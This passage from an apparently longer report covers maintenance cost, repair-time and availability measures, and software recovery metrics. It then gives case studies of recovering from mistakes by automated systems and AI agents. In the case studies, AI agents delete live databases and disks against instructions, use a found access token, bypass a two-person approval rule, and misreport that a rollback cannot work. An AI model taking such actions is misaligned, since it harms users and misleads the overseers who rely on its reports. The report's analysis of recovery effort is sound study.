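|---|---|---|
| Danger to people | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Engineers must redesign the item |
| Interrupted operations | Cost less than the lost output and repairs it prevents | No scheduled task, though a redesign may pay |
| Only the cost of repair | Cost less than the repairs it prevents | No scheduled task, though a redesign may pay |
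| Hidden: nobody notices until they need the item | Keep the item dependable enough for when they do | A periodic test to find the failure, or a redesign |

The task must also suit the way the item fails. Replacing a part at a fixed age makes sense only if failures become much more likely at some identifiable age and most parts survive until then. Inspection makes sense only if the part shows signs of trouble early enough for someone to act. The method considers inspection before overhaul, so mechanics take apart only the units that show such signs and have fewer chances to introduce a fault.

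Engineers would let a corridor lamp in an office building run to failure, which means scheduling no maintenance for it. Anyone can see when it fails, the failure is harmless, and replacing lamps early would waste good ones. A smoke damper, a flap that closes an air duct during a fire, stays open for years, so nobody would notice that it had jammed until a fire broke out. Someone therefore has to test it periodically, even though the tester might forget to reconnect it afterwards.

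Recovery cost is part of the calculation in the two economic rows. A task that costs $200 and has a one in ten chance of causing a $6,000 fault has an expected cost of $800, and an engineer should compare that figure with the cost of the failures the task prevents. For the damper, the engineer has to weigh the danger of a careless test against the danger of an undetected jam, which remains if nobody tests it.

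### Too often and too seldom in the same machine

Some parts of a system can need more maintenance than others. In *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment*, Mullor, Mulero and Trottini (2024) used ten years of records from eight motor-operated safety valves at a nuclear power plant. Each had two components, an electrical actuator and the mechanical valve itself. The plant serviced both every 180 days, an interval based on rules of thumb.

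Mullor and colleagues searched for the cheapest maintenance intervals that would not lower the equipment's average reliability. They arrived at 270 days for the actuator and 176 for the valve, which would save nearly €150 a year. By this estimate, the plant had been servicing the actuators much too often and the valves very slightly too seldom, so a blanket rule to intervene less would have been wrong for the valves.

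### Which inputs are hard to estimate?

The cost of a service is usually on an invoice, but the other inputs are less certain. De Carlo and Arleo warn that companies often lack data on maintenance work and faults, and that indirect costs are especially hard to establish. They put the cost of corrective maintenance at three or four times that of preventive maintenance. In Mullor and colleagues' figures, corrective maintenance costs about four times as much as preventive maintenance for the valve and ten times as much for the actuator.

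The effect of servicing on a machine's condition is even harder to estimate. Mullor and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as good as new) and fitted four models to the same records. For the valve component, the models fitted the data almost equally well, but their estimates ranged from 0.33 to 0.76. Because the scale stops at zero, none of the models could have shown that servicing made a machine's condition worse.

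More data would help, but maintenance records are biased because machines that are likely to fail are often serviced more. Suppose a fragile machine would fail nine times a year without servicing and fails six times with monthly servicing, while a sturdy machine fails twice with a single service. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that servicing causes failures. In *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this bias using data from more than 4,000 maintenance contracts. They trained one neural network to generate plausible outcomes for the service frequencies each machine had not received. They then used these and the observed outcomes to train a second network to predict failures and overhauls at any frequency.

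Since nobody can observe what would have happened at another maintenance frequency, Vanderschueren and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data. They kept the real characteristics of the machines and generated the failures and overhauls with formulas. The resulting schedules cost 7% more than the ideal ones, compared with 11% more for schedules from an ordinary neural network without the correction and 24% more when every machine had the same schedule.

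In those formulas, however, extra servicing always reduces failures, so the test shows that the method can measure a benefit but not that it could detect harm. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the servicing and the failures. Vanderschueren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption in practice. If a technician hears a bearing grinding and adds a service without recording why, the analysis may wrongly treat the service as the cause of the failure that follows.

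Rough inputs can be good enough. Because of the square root, an estimate of *c* + *p*·*r* that is four times too low only halves the interval, which raises the total cost by 25% in the pump example. Leaving out a large recovery cost is a much bigger error. If fixing an induced fault costs $60,000, an owner who assumes that servicing is harmless and keeps servicing every 200 hours pays nearly three times the minimum. To avoid that, the owner needs at least rough values for *p* and *r*. The contract data that Vanderschueren and colleagues used provide neither, because they give the number of failures and their average cost but not which failures the servicing caused.

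## How is the human effort of restoring a system measured?

In the pump example, an induced fault cost $6,000. To calculate a figure like that, an engineer needs to know how long the repair takes, how many people work on it and how long the machine stands idle. Maintenance engineers measure these separately. The table applies their measures to the two controllers whose settings the agent got wrong.

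| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time (diagnosis and the repair itself) | 15 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Labour-hours (everyone's time, including driving and the escort on the roof) | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Downtime (from the mistake until the controller works again) | 20 minutes | 26 hours |

A manager's choice of measure hardly matters for controller A, but controller B's repair time excludes more than half of the labour and most of the outage.

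### Mean time to repair

The best-known measure is mean time to repair (MTTR), the average elapsed time needed to repair a failed system. NASA's *Mean Time to Repair Predictions* includes the time spent finding the fault, taking the equipment apart, swapping the faulty part, reassembling and aligning the equipment, and checking that it works. It excludes time spent filling in requisitions, fetching tools, taking breaks or waiting for parts.

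Engineers often want this figure before the system exists. They estimate a repair time for each part and weight it by how often that part fails. If λᵢ is the failure rate of part *i* and *R*ᵢ is its repair time:

MTTR = Σ(λᵢ·*R*ᵢ) / Σλᵢ

NASA's example has three units that astronauts can replace in orbit.

| Unit | Failures per million hours (λ) | Repair time in hours (*R*) | λ·*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
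| 1 | 12.7 | 4.5 | 57.15 |
| 2 | 500.0 | 2.3 | 1,150.00 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 11.4 | 25.08 |
| Total | 514.9 | | 1,232.23 |

Dividing 1,232.23 by 514.9 gives an MTTR of 2.39 hours. A plain average of the three repair times would be 6.07 hours, which would overstate the workload because unit 2 accounts for 97% of the failures. But the weighting means that unit 3 barely affects the MTTR, which would rise by only three minutes if unit 3's repair time doubled to 22.8 hours.

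An operator could use the same formula for an agent's mistakes, with λᵢ as the rate at which the agent breaks device i. If the agent mostly broke devices like controller A, the MTTR would be reassuringly low even if a device like controller B took a long time to repair.

The method comes from the military. The US Department of Defense's *Maintainability Prediction* (MIL-HDBK-472, 1966) set out four procedures for predicting repair times, all of which depend on failure rates and the time each repair takes. A textbook chapter, *Predicting and Demonstrating Repair Times*, still calls the handbook's methods the best known. The first procedure was based on repairs to the B-52's bombing and navigation system. It predicts how long a repair will take by breaking it into small standard actions, such as opening and closing the cover over an aircraft's radar, that take nearly the same time on different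 systems.

The Department of Defense cautioned that nobody had properly tested whether the four procedures applied generally or agreed with one another. It also defined maintainability as the probability of restoring an item within a given time when people follow the prescribed procedures and have the prescribed resources. A prediction based on that definition is a poor guide to how long restoration will take when the only technician is on another job.

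### Downtime and availability

The first procedure in the 1966 handbook adds the waits in stages. Active repair time and administrative time make up the time to repair one malfunction. Multiplying that time by the number of malfunctions, then adding logistic time and the time for a final test, gives "system downtime". Adding the initial delay would give the total, but the Department of Defense omitted that step because its method for estimating the delay needed more work. For controller B, this omission would have left out much of the outage.

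Engineers use these times to calculate availability, the share of time for which a system is fit for use. The first of two common formulas counts only repair time:

inherent availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures. A US military vehicle specification, *MIL-T-62531(AT)*, uses this formula to set a minimum availability and excludes time spent waiting for supplies. The second formula counts all downtime:

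operational availability = MTBM / (MTBM + mean downtime)

Mean time between maintenance (MTBM) covers both planned and unplanned maintenance. NASA's *Availability What is it* includes repairs, scheduled servicing, logistic delays and administrative delays in the corresponding downtime.

Suppose controller B fails once every 10,000 hours of operation and gets no scheduled servicing. Its inherent availability, which counts only the 3.5 hours of repair time, is 99.965%. Its operational availability, which counts all 26 hours of downtime, is 99.741%. The first figure is fairer to the manufacturer, who can't control how far away the technician lives, but the second is closer to what the tenants experience.

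Neither figure distinguishes frequent short outages from rare long ones. A system that fails every 100 hours and takes one hour to restore has the same 99% availability as one that fails every 10,000 hours and takes 100 hours to restore.

### Why elapsed time hides effort

Suppose two systems fail equally often and each takes two hours to repair, but the first needs one technician and the second needs six for the full two hours. Their MTTR and availability are identical, although each repair takes 2 labour-hours for the first system and 12 for the second. A company with six technicians could repair six systems of the first kind at once, but only one of the second.

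NASA's predictions assume that one person does all the tasks in sequence unless the analyst notes otherwise, so repair time and labour are normally the same. For larger crews, engineers can use labour-hours instead of elapsed time in the MTTR formula. The software company PTC does this to calculate mean labour-hours per repair. It also calculates a version that includes time lost to false alarms, which would matter to an operator who must repeatedly check whether an agent has broken something.

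A broader measure divides all maintenance labour by the hours a machine operates. *Design for the Maintainer* (Fuchs and Inaba, 1981, NADC-79218-60), a study for the US Navy, reported this measure for the F-14A fighter and the SH-2F helicopter.

| Labour-hours per flight hour | F-14A | SH-2F |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Corrective maintenance | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Total, including support work and required modifications | 43.2 | 24.7 |

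The Navy therefore needed more than five working days of one person's labour for each flight hour of the F-14A fighter, and about three for the SH-2F helicopter. Although the helicopter needed less labour, it had all its systems working 49% of the time, compared with 52% for the fighter. Civil aircraft may need much less work. Human Factors 101's *Human reliability in maintenance* cites an Australian Transport Safety Bureau estimate of 12 hours of maintenance per flight hour.

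These ratios are useful for deciding how many people to employ, but they are a poor guide to how much labour a single recovery takes. They include more than corrective work, which made up only 38% of the F-14A's total. They also combine the frequency of faults with the effort each one takes, so a hundred repairs of one labour-hour each give the same ratio as one repair of a hundred labour-hours. Fuchs and Inaba warn that technicians and managers tended to record labour in ways that justified overtime or more staff.

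### Why the mean hides the longest repairs

Suppose a technician completes nine repairs in one hour each and a tenth in 41 hours. The mean repair time is (9 × 1 + 41) / 10 = 5 hours, although no repair took close to five hours. A manager who scheduled five hours for each repair would allow four hours too many for nine of them and 36 hours too few for the tenth.

Engineers therefore also report the time within which a given percentage of repairs is finished. PTC's software, following the 1966 handbook, can calculate this time for any percentage the user chooses. In this example, 90% of repairs are finished within one hour, so the long repair would show up in a 95% figure but not in the 90% figure.

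With more data, engineers often fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the repair times follow a bell curve. It suits repair times because they cannot fall below zero, most cluster around a typical value, and a few are very long. NASA attributes the long ones to difficult diagnosis or awkward removal, for example when nuts have rusted in place.

The shape also makes sense if difficulties multiply. An inexperienced technician might take twice as long over every step, and a cramped space might double the time again. When many independent factors multiply in this way, the logarithm of the total time is a sum of their logarithms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

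If the logarithms have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then:

median = e^*m*

mean = e^(*m* + *s*²/2)

In a lognormal distribution of repair times, the mean exceeds the median, and the gap widens as *s*, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, grows. NASA's worked example has nine repairs lasting from 1.3 to 3.9 hours, with *s* = 0.371 and a mean logarithm, *m*, of 0.791. Fuchs and Inaba found that half the maintenance jobs on the F-14A's flight hydraulic system took 2.25 hours or less, while a quarter took between 4.2 and 12 hours. A lognormal curve through the 2.25-hour and 4.2-hour points has *s* = 0.93.

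| Hours, from the lognormal curve | NASA's example | F-14A hydraulics |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% finished within | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 99% finished within | 5.2 | 19.4 |

The typical repair takes about the same time in both cases, but a manager would need much more slack for the hydraulics. The curve is only an approximation, and it puts about 3.5% of the hydraulic jobs beyond 12 hours, where the Navy's data stop. Even within that limit, each long job occupied two to four people, so it could take from about 8 to 48 labour-hours.

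Fuchs and Inaba doubted that the work itself required such long times. When analysts timed the individual steps of a job, they seldom found a reason for a long tail, and the totals were usually well below the times in the Navy's records. Fuchs and Inaba blamed most of the excess on poor equipment design and on mistakes that technicians noticed and corrected during the same job. Such mistakes lengthen the repair time but never appear in the records as errors.

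### Errors and diagnosis in the Navy study

The accident studies could not show what share of maintenance jobs go wrong. Fuchs and Inaba came closer by using the Navy's routine maintenance records. On the F-14A, technicians removed a good unit by mistake in 14.5% of the relevant corrective jobs. In another 9.8%, they either missed a faulty unit or did damage, including by repairing something incorrectly. Because the 9.8% includes missed faults, it is not a pure rate of maintenance-induced faults.

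The rates varied widely between kinds of equipment. For the TF-30 engine, the combined rate for missed faults and damage was 34%, nearly all of it damage, so roughly one job in three created a new problem. Technicians working on the AWG-9, the fighter's radar and weapons control system, removed good units 21% of the time, while the system's built-in test equipment was wrong only 12% of the time. Fuchs and Inaba suggest that technicians had learned to distrust the equipment without realising that their own judgement was worse.

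These rates are based on inference. Fuchs and Inaba counted a removed unit as good if the repair workshop could not reproduce the defect, although an intermittent fault can fail to appear during testing. They inferred a missed fault when technicians kept repairing the same system after successive flights and then stopped. For ambiguous defects, such as a loose part, they generally blamed maintenance if someone had worked on the equipment in the previous two days, although some of those parts may have come loose on their own. The rates also omit mistakes that technicians corrected before finishing the job, so they could be too low.

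A wrong diagnosis can also distort the MTTR. Suppose a technician spends two hours replacing a good unit, and a colleague spends two hours the next day replacing the bad one. If the records list these as two repairs, the MTTR is still two hours, although the recovery took four hours of work and an extra night of downtime.

There seems to be no well-established figure for the share of repair time spent on diagnosis. NASA names difficult diagnosis as a cause of long repairs but doesn't quantify it. The 14.5% is only indirect evidence that diagnosis was a large problem for the Navy, because it measures wrong removals rather than hours. Someone budgeting for an agent's mistakes would have to time diagnosis separately, particularly where the fault shows up in other devices first, as with controller B.

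### Change failures and recovery time in software

Software teams also track how often their work causes problems and how long they take to recover. The most widely used measures come from DORA, a research programme at Google. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments (releases of new or altered software) that need immediate intervention. The failed deployment recovery time is how long it takes to recover from such a deployment. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of an incident in the live system.

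DORA used to call its recovery measure "mean time to recover". *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that it mixed failures caused by a software change with those caused by outside events, such as a data centre outage. In 2023 DORA restricted it to failures caused by changes. The measure is now the software counterpart of recovery time for maintenance-induced failures, the kind of recovery an agent's mistakes would require.

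DORA's 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 participants. It asked how long restoring service generally takes after a change has degraded it.

| Usual recovery time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 21.3% |
| An hour to a day | 35.3% |
| A day to a week | 28.0% |
| A week to a month | 9.4% |
| More than a month | 5.9% |

Even in software, where people can often restore the old version remotely, more than 40% of respondents said that recovery usually takes over a day. Of the respondents, 38% put their change fail rate above 16%, and almost half put their rework rate above 16%.

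The survey responses are people's estimates of what usually happens. A team that releases software twice a year counts as much as one that releases it twice a day, and the rare 41-hour recovery doesn't show up in answers about the usual one. The survey also measured elapsed time, so a recovery that occupied one engineer looks the same as one that occupied ten if both took equally long. It didn't separate out recoveries that required someone to visit a machine.

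AI has made these measures more prominent. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the programme's finding that AI raises the rate at which teams deliver software but often reduces stability. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reported in February that AI-driven changes were breaking more often and taking longer to fix. CircleCI sells tools that automatically build and test software, and its data come from the use of those tools.

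By October the trend had improved. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a CircleCI newsletter, drew on more than 22 million automated runs from August and reported that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. A main branch is the shared copy of a program's code, and a team can often repair it before any customer notices, so these recoveries usually take less effort than the ones in DORA's survey.

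DORA measures the time until service is restored, which can be well before the recovery is complete. If a faulty release charges 3,000 customers twice, an engineer might reinstall the old version in ten minutes, but staff would still have to refund the customers. At two minutes per refund, that would take another 100 labour-hours.

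## What has it taken to undo the mistakes of automated systems?

Published accounts of real mistakes rarely include the labour-hours that recovery took. Most include the time between the failure and the return of service, and some identify the people who did the work. The table lists eight cases in order of what recovery required, from data that someone could copy back to vehicles that outsiders had to move.

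| Case | Kind of system | Time to recover | Who did the work | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: a deleted database | AI agent | About a day | The customer, with Replit's rollback feature | Nothing known |
| PocketOS, April 2026: a deleted database | AI agent | About two days | The founder, his customers and the hosting company | A normal weekend's trading |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026: a deleted television season | None: a person deleted it | Premiere postponed to 2027 | The show's makers | The original edit |
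| Amazon Web Services, December 2025: an outage in China | AI agent | About 13 hours | Amazon | Nothing known |
| Optus, November 2023: a national phone and internet outage | Ordinary automation | 12 hours | Engineers at 14 sites, with a contractor's staff in India | Emergency calls and up to a day's trade |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024: crashed computers | Ordinary automation | Hours to days | Mostly the customers' own technicians | Working time |
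| An Australian telecommunications company, 2018: needless call-outs | Described as AI, design unknown | Unknown | Staff who tried to stop it | The cost of the trips |
| Waymo, December 2025: stalled robotaxis | AI driving system | Undisclosed | Remote staff, retrieval crews and first responders | Time for emergency crews, including 40 minutes for an ambulance |

AI agents that take written requests did the damage in three of the eight cases. Waymo's cars also fit the definition of an agent, because an AI system drives them, but they do only one job. The clearest figure for how long a mistake took to make is nine seconds, in the PocketOS case.

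### Data restored from copies or rebuilt by hand

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code for customers. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. On 19 July, the day after he made the deletion public, Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", according to the AI Incident Database.

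The agent had been wrong about whether a rollback could restore the database, the fact that mattered most for how much work recovery would take. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the changes a rollback reverses. A customer who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding the database by hand. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. Lemkin seems to have recovered his data within about a day, but none of these accounts says how many hours he or Replit's staff spent on it.

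The PocketOS case was more expensive, although the data was also restored. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working on a test version of the system. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

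The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations. He expected the billing corrections alone to take weeks. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

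In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced that the deleted data had been recovered. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone.

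According to Good Morning America, Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. That figure leaves out nearly all the delay, since Crane had tried to alert the chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion. The rental firms worked without their records for about two days. Suppose 20 of them each had one employee reconstructing bookings for eight hours. That would be 160 labour-hours of work that would have been unnecessary if Railway had found its backup on Friday afternoon.

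Restoring the database probably created more work. The firms had taken new bookings over the weekend, and someone had to combine these with the recovered records. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's covers this step. Controller A would have had a similar problem, because the caretaker's new schedule would have clashed with the saved copy.

The television case appeared at first to be the most costly deletion by an AI agent. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that the production company let an AI agent into its server, where it deleted a fully edited season and many hundreds of days of work. The premiere was set for 22 November, less than six weeks away, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*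 (Gil, 2026).

Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the show's makers could edit the season again, but TV4 had to postpone it to 2027.

The case still shows what recovery involves when the backup fails. The figure of "many hundreds of days" came from the same sources as the mistaken claim about AI, so it may also be wrong. Even if it is right, the second edit may go faster than the first, because the editors already know which scenes they want. But repeating even 100 days of editing, at eight hours a day, would take 800 labour-hours, while restoring a working backup might take one person an afternoon.

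Where a backup is kept can matter as much as having one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion fund, with no AI agent involved. The fund had copies in more than one region, but those were deleted too. It recovered because it had also kept a backup with another company.

### A service that engineers had to restore

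In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited the engineer's unusually broad access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China was offline for roughly 13 hours.

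Amazon has publicly blamed misconfigured access rather than the AI. The two explanations are compatible, because the access made the deletion possible and the agent picked deletion as the way to fix a bug.

The 13-hour recovery could have taken little labour or a lot. If one engineer started an automatic rebuild and checked on it for ten minutes each hour, it took about two labour-hours. If ten engineers worked throughout, it took 130. Wang and colleagues add that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

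### People sent to the equipment

Optus, a large Australian phone and internet company, lost its whole national network at 4.05am on 8 November 2023. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* traces the failure to a scheduled upgrade at an exchange belonging to Optus's parent company, Singtel. The upgrade sent a surge of changed routing information into the Optus network. About 90 routers, the devices that direct traffic, reached a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves. This was ordinary automation, and the manufacturer said the routers had "performed as configured".

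The people running the network were fully at work on the problem by 4.37am but did not begin the main repair, a reboot, until 10.30am, more than halfway through the 12 hours. By 4pm they had restored service for 99% of customers. The parliamentary timeline doesn't show how much of the time before the reboot went on finding the cause and how much on getting people into position.

They needed people in position because the outage had disabled the usual means of repair. As iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports, Optus could not reboot the routers remotely while its network was down, so it had to send people to 14 sites across Australia to reboot about 100 devices. Controller B had the same weakness, since the only line for correcting its settings was the one the wrong settings had disrupted. Optus also had to coordinate with staff in India from Nokia, which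 manages its network. Optus had rehearsed losing the network in one state, Western Australia, but had no plan for losing the whole network.

Any estimate of the labour depends on how many people took part. Suppose two engineers worked at each of the 14 sites for the five and a half hours after the reboot began, and 20 others worked on diagnosis and coordination for the full 12 hours. The site work would come to 2 × 14 × 5.5 = 154 labour-hours and the rest to 20 × 12 = 240, or 394 in total. Both headcounts are assumptions, and doubling them would double the total. The estimate excludes everyone outside the technical teams, such as the staff who dealt with customers and the officials from several government departments who followed the outage through the day.

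Even a much higher figure for labour would be a small part of the recovery cost. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses, some of which lost as much as a day's trade. Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* reports that a refund for the lost day would have come to between A$1 and A$2 per customer, which Optus considered too little to be meaningful. Across all subscribers, that would have been roughly A$10 million to A$20 million. Instead of refunds, Optus gave most customers extra data, which was of no use to anyone with an unlimited plan.

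Nine days after the outage, Optus was discussing A$430,000 in financial compensation with customers and had paid A$36,000. It argued that telecommunications companies had never fully compensated business customers for lost trade and that doing so would set a precedent for other essential services. If each of the 400,000 small businesses lost only A$100, they lost A$40 million in total and would have had to absorb nearly all of it.

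No payment could restore the emergency calls that failed. Optus first reported about 230 of them and checked on the callers' welfare. The network was working again within 12 hours, but it took Optus until January 2024, eleven weeks after the outage, to find that at least 2,697 calls had failed. An employee had used the wrong search setting when extracting the records, so the company had not known to check on most of the people affected.

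Ordinary automation also caused the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many of the others kept crashing during startup, before they could download a correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. If a tenth of the 8.5 million needed this repair and each took 15 minutes, the repairs took more than 200,000 labour-hours, mostly from people who did not work for CrowdStrike.

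*Incident 194* in the AI Incident Database describes a 2018 case at an Australian telecommunications company that had introduced an AI program to manage network faults. The company expected to save more than a quarter of its operating costs. Instead, the program dispatched far too many technicians, and the team responsible for it allegedly couldn't stop it. Wang and colleagues observe that stopping the program would not have called back the people and equipment already on the move.

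The database entry for this case is based on a single blog post from 2020, *A Lesson Worth $11 Million*, and doesn't name the company. The technician's time on the trip to controller B cost $480. If the $11 million in the post's title was the cost of needless trips, the program must have ordered about 23,000 of them at that price. The case shows how an automated system could waste field labour on a large scale, but it is too poorly documented to establish how much this one wasted.

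### Work left to outsiders

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still in the road.

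SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, summarised the consequences after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Someone had to retrieve the car manually in at least 63 instances, about 4% of the stalls, and first responders removed at least two cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

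Stopping to ask for help is normally cautious behavior for an automated system. It became harmful here because the requests exceeded Waymo's recovery capacity, which is how many failed systems the available people can restore in a given time. Suppose 50 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 3,000 an hour in total. At 2,000 requests an hour, a car waits very little. If requests double to 4,000 an hour, 1,000 are still unanswered after the first hour, and a car that joins the queue then waits 20 minutes, which is long enough to block a street.

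The real delays may have been worse than a simple queue model would predict. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests when they have more than they can handle. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happened, a worker who answered requests in order of arrival could end up helping a car that had nowhere to go.

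Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. At the hearing, its representatives said they had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way of ranking problems by urgency. But they declined to disclose how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers there were for each car, or when the company would have more capacity. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the labour involved or judge whether the company could cope with another blackout.

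City officials told the hearing that removing the cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on first responders. Smith goes further and argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. The word is accurate because when a fire crew moves a robotaxi, taxpayers pay for work that the company's own crews would otherwise do. Someone else may also need the fire crew at that time.

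What Waymo pays people to help its cars shows at least part of the cost of recovery. A robotaxi can't close its own doors, so it can't drive off if a passenger leaves one open. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes a delivery driver in Atlanta who was offered $6.25 for accepting the job of closing a door and $5 more for completing it. Drivers in Los Angeles reported earning up to $24 for closing a door, and a tow could pay up to $80. When a door is left open, the passenger has made the mistake, not the car, but someone still has to travel to the car for a task that takes seconds.

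These payments don't cover all the labour either. Workers could spend up to an hour looking for the car, and the offer in Atlanta was a fixed sum, so the worker, not Waymo, bears the risk of a long search. A driver who found the car in ten minutes would be well paid at $11.25, but one who took an hour would earn the same amount, before paying for fuel.

The retrieval prices also leave out most of the harm. At $80 each, the 63 retrievals during the blackout would have cost Waymo $5,040, which does not account for the 40 minutes the ambulance lost or the people stuck behind the stalled cars.

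### When repair fails

The cases so far ended in at least a partial recovery, but Wang and colleagues also counted incidents in which repair failed. They collected their 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by autonomy. Autonomy was low if a person took part at each step and high if the agent made decisions and acted on them between points of human involvement. They coded 42 incidents as having "no effective repair", meaning the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a meaningful remedy.

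| Autonomy | Incidents | No effective repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 453 | 22 | 4.9% |
| High | 242 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Total | 695 | 42 | 6.0% |

The higher share at high autonomy is weak evidence that autonomy makes mistakes harder to repair. Chance could explain a gap of this size (p = 0.07 in a simple test). The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly from recent years, so they involve different products and perhaps different reporting habits. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences in their counts.

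The repair problem changes as systems become more autonomous. At low autonomy, what needed repair was usually text the system had written. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft's correction held for only three days, and the system kept producing new false statements. A lasting correction was still possible in principle, because nothing outside the system had to be restored.

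When agents had high autonomy, people had to reverse what the agent had done, and they could do so only if it had left the means intact. A user of Google's Antigravity, a coding agent, asked it to clear one project's temporary files. The agent deleted everything on the section of the disk that held the project, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

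In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. Even if the gym had added the name again, other people might have moved up in the meantime, and giving the place back would have meant taking it from one of them. The stranger had no obvious way to find out why they had lost their place.

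The figure of 42 does not measure how many recoveries were difficult. Wang and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of a different problem, an action that finished before anyone could intervene. The company got its data back, so its repair was effective, even though its customers spent a weekend working without their records. The other 653 incidents could include many cases like this, along with others that took five minutes to correct.

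### Why the incidents give no rate

Wang and colleagues warn that public databases may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and that failures organisations catch internally rarely appear. Their search also missed some incidents. They checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, they missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as they included.

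The databases also lack the information most useful for estimating recovery cost. Neither records whether anyone could undo the outcome or who bore it. The entry for the telecommunications bot gives a date, a description of the harm and several classifications, but not the number of technicians, trips or hours.

The information in the records often comes from the first reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours in Crane's post was how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, and his customers were already operating again on the old backup. The lost data was restored soon afterwards. Anyone relying on that entry would overstate the permanent loss and miss the manual work, which was probably the larger burden.

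As with maintenance jobs, calculating a rate would also require counting all the actions, including those that went well, and the mistakes that people corrected without telling anyone. Those small corrections could matter a great deal. At the prices in the example of the two controllers, a hundred mistakes like the one on controller A would cost $2,000 to undo, more than the $1,570 for controller B, and probably none would appear in an incident database.

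## How far can AI agents undo their own mistakes?

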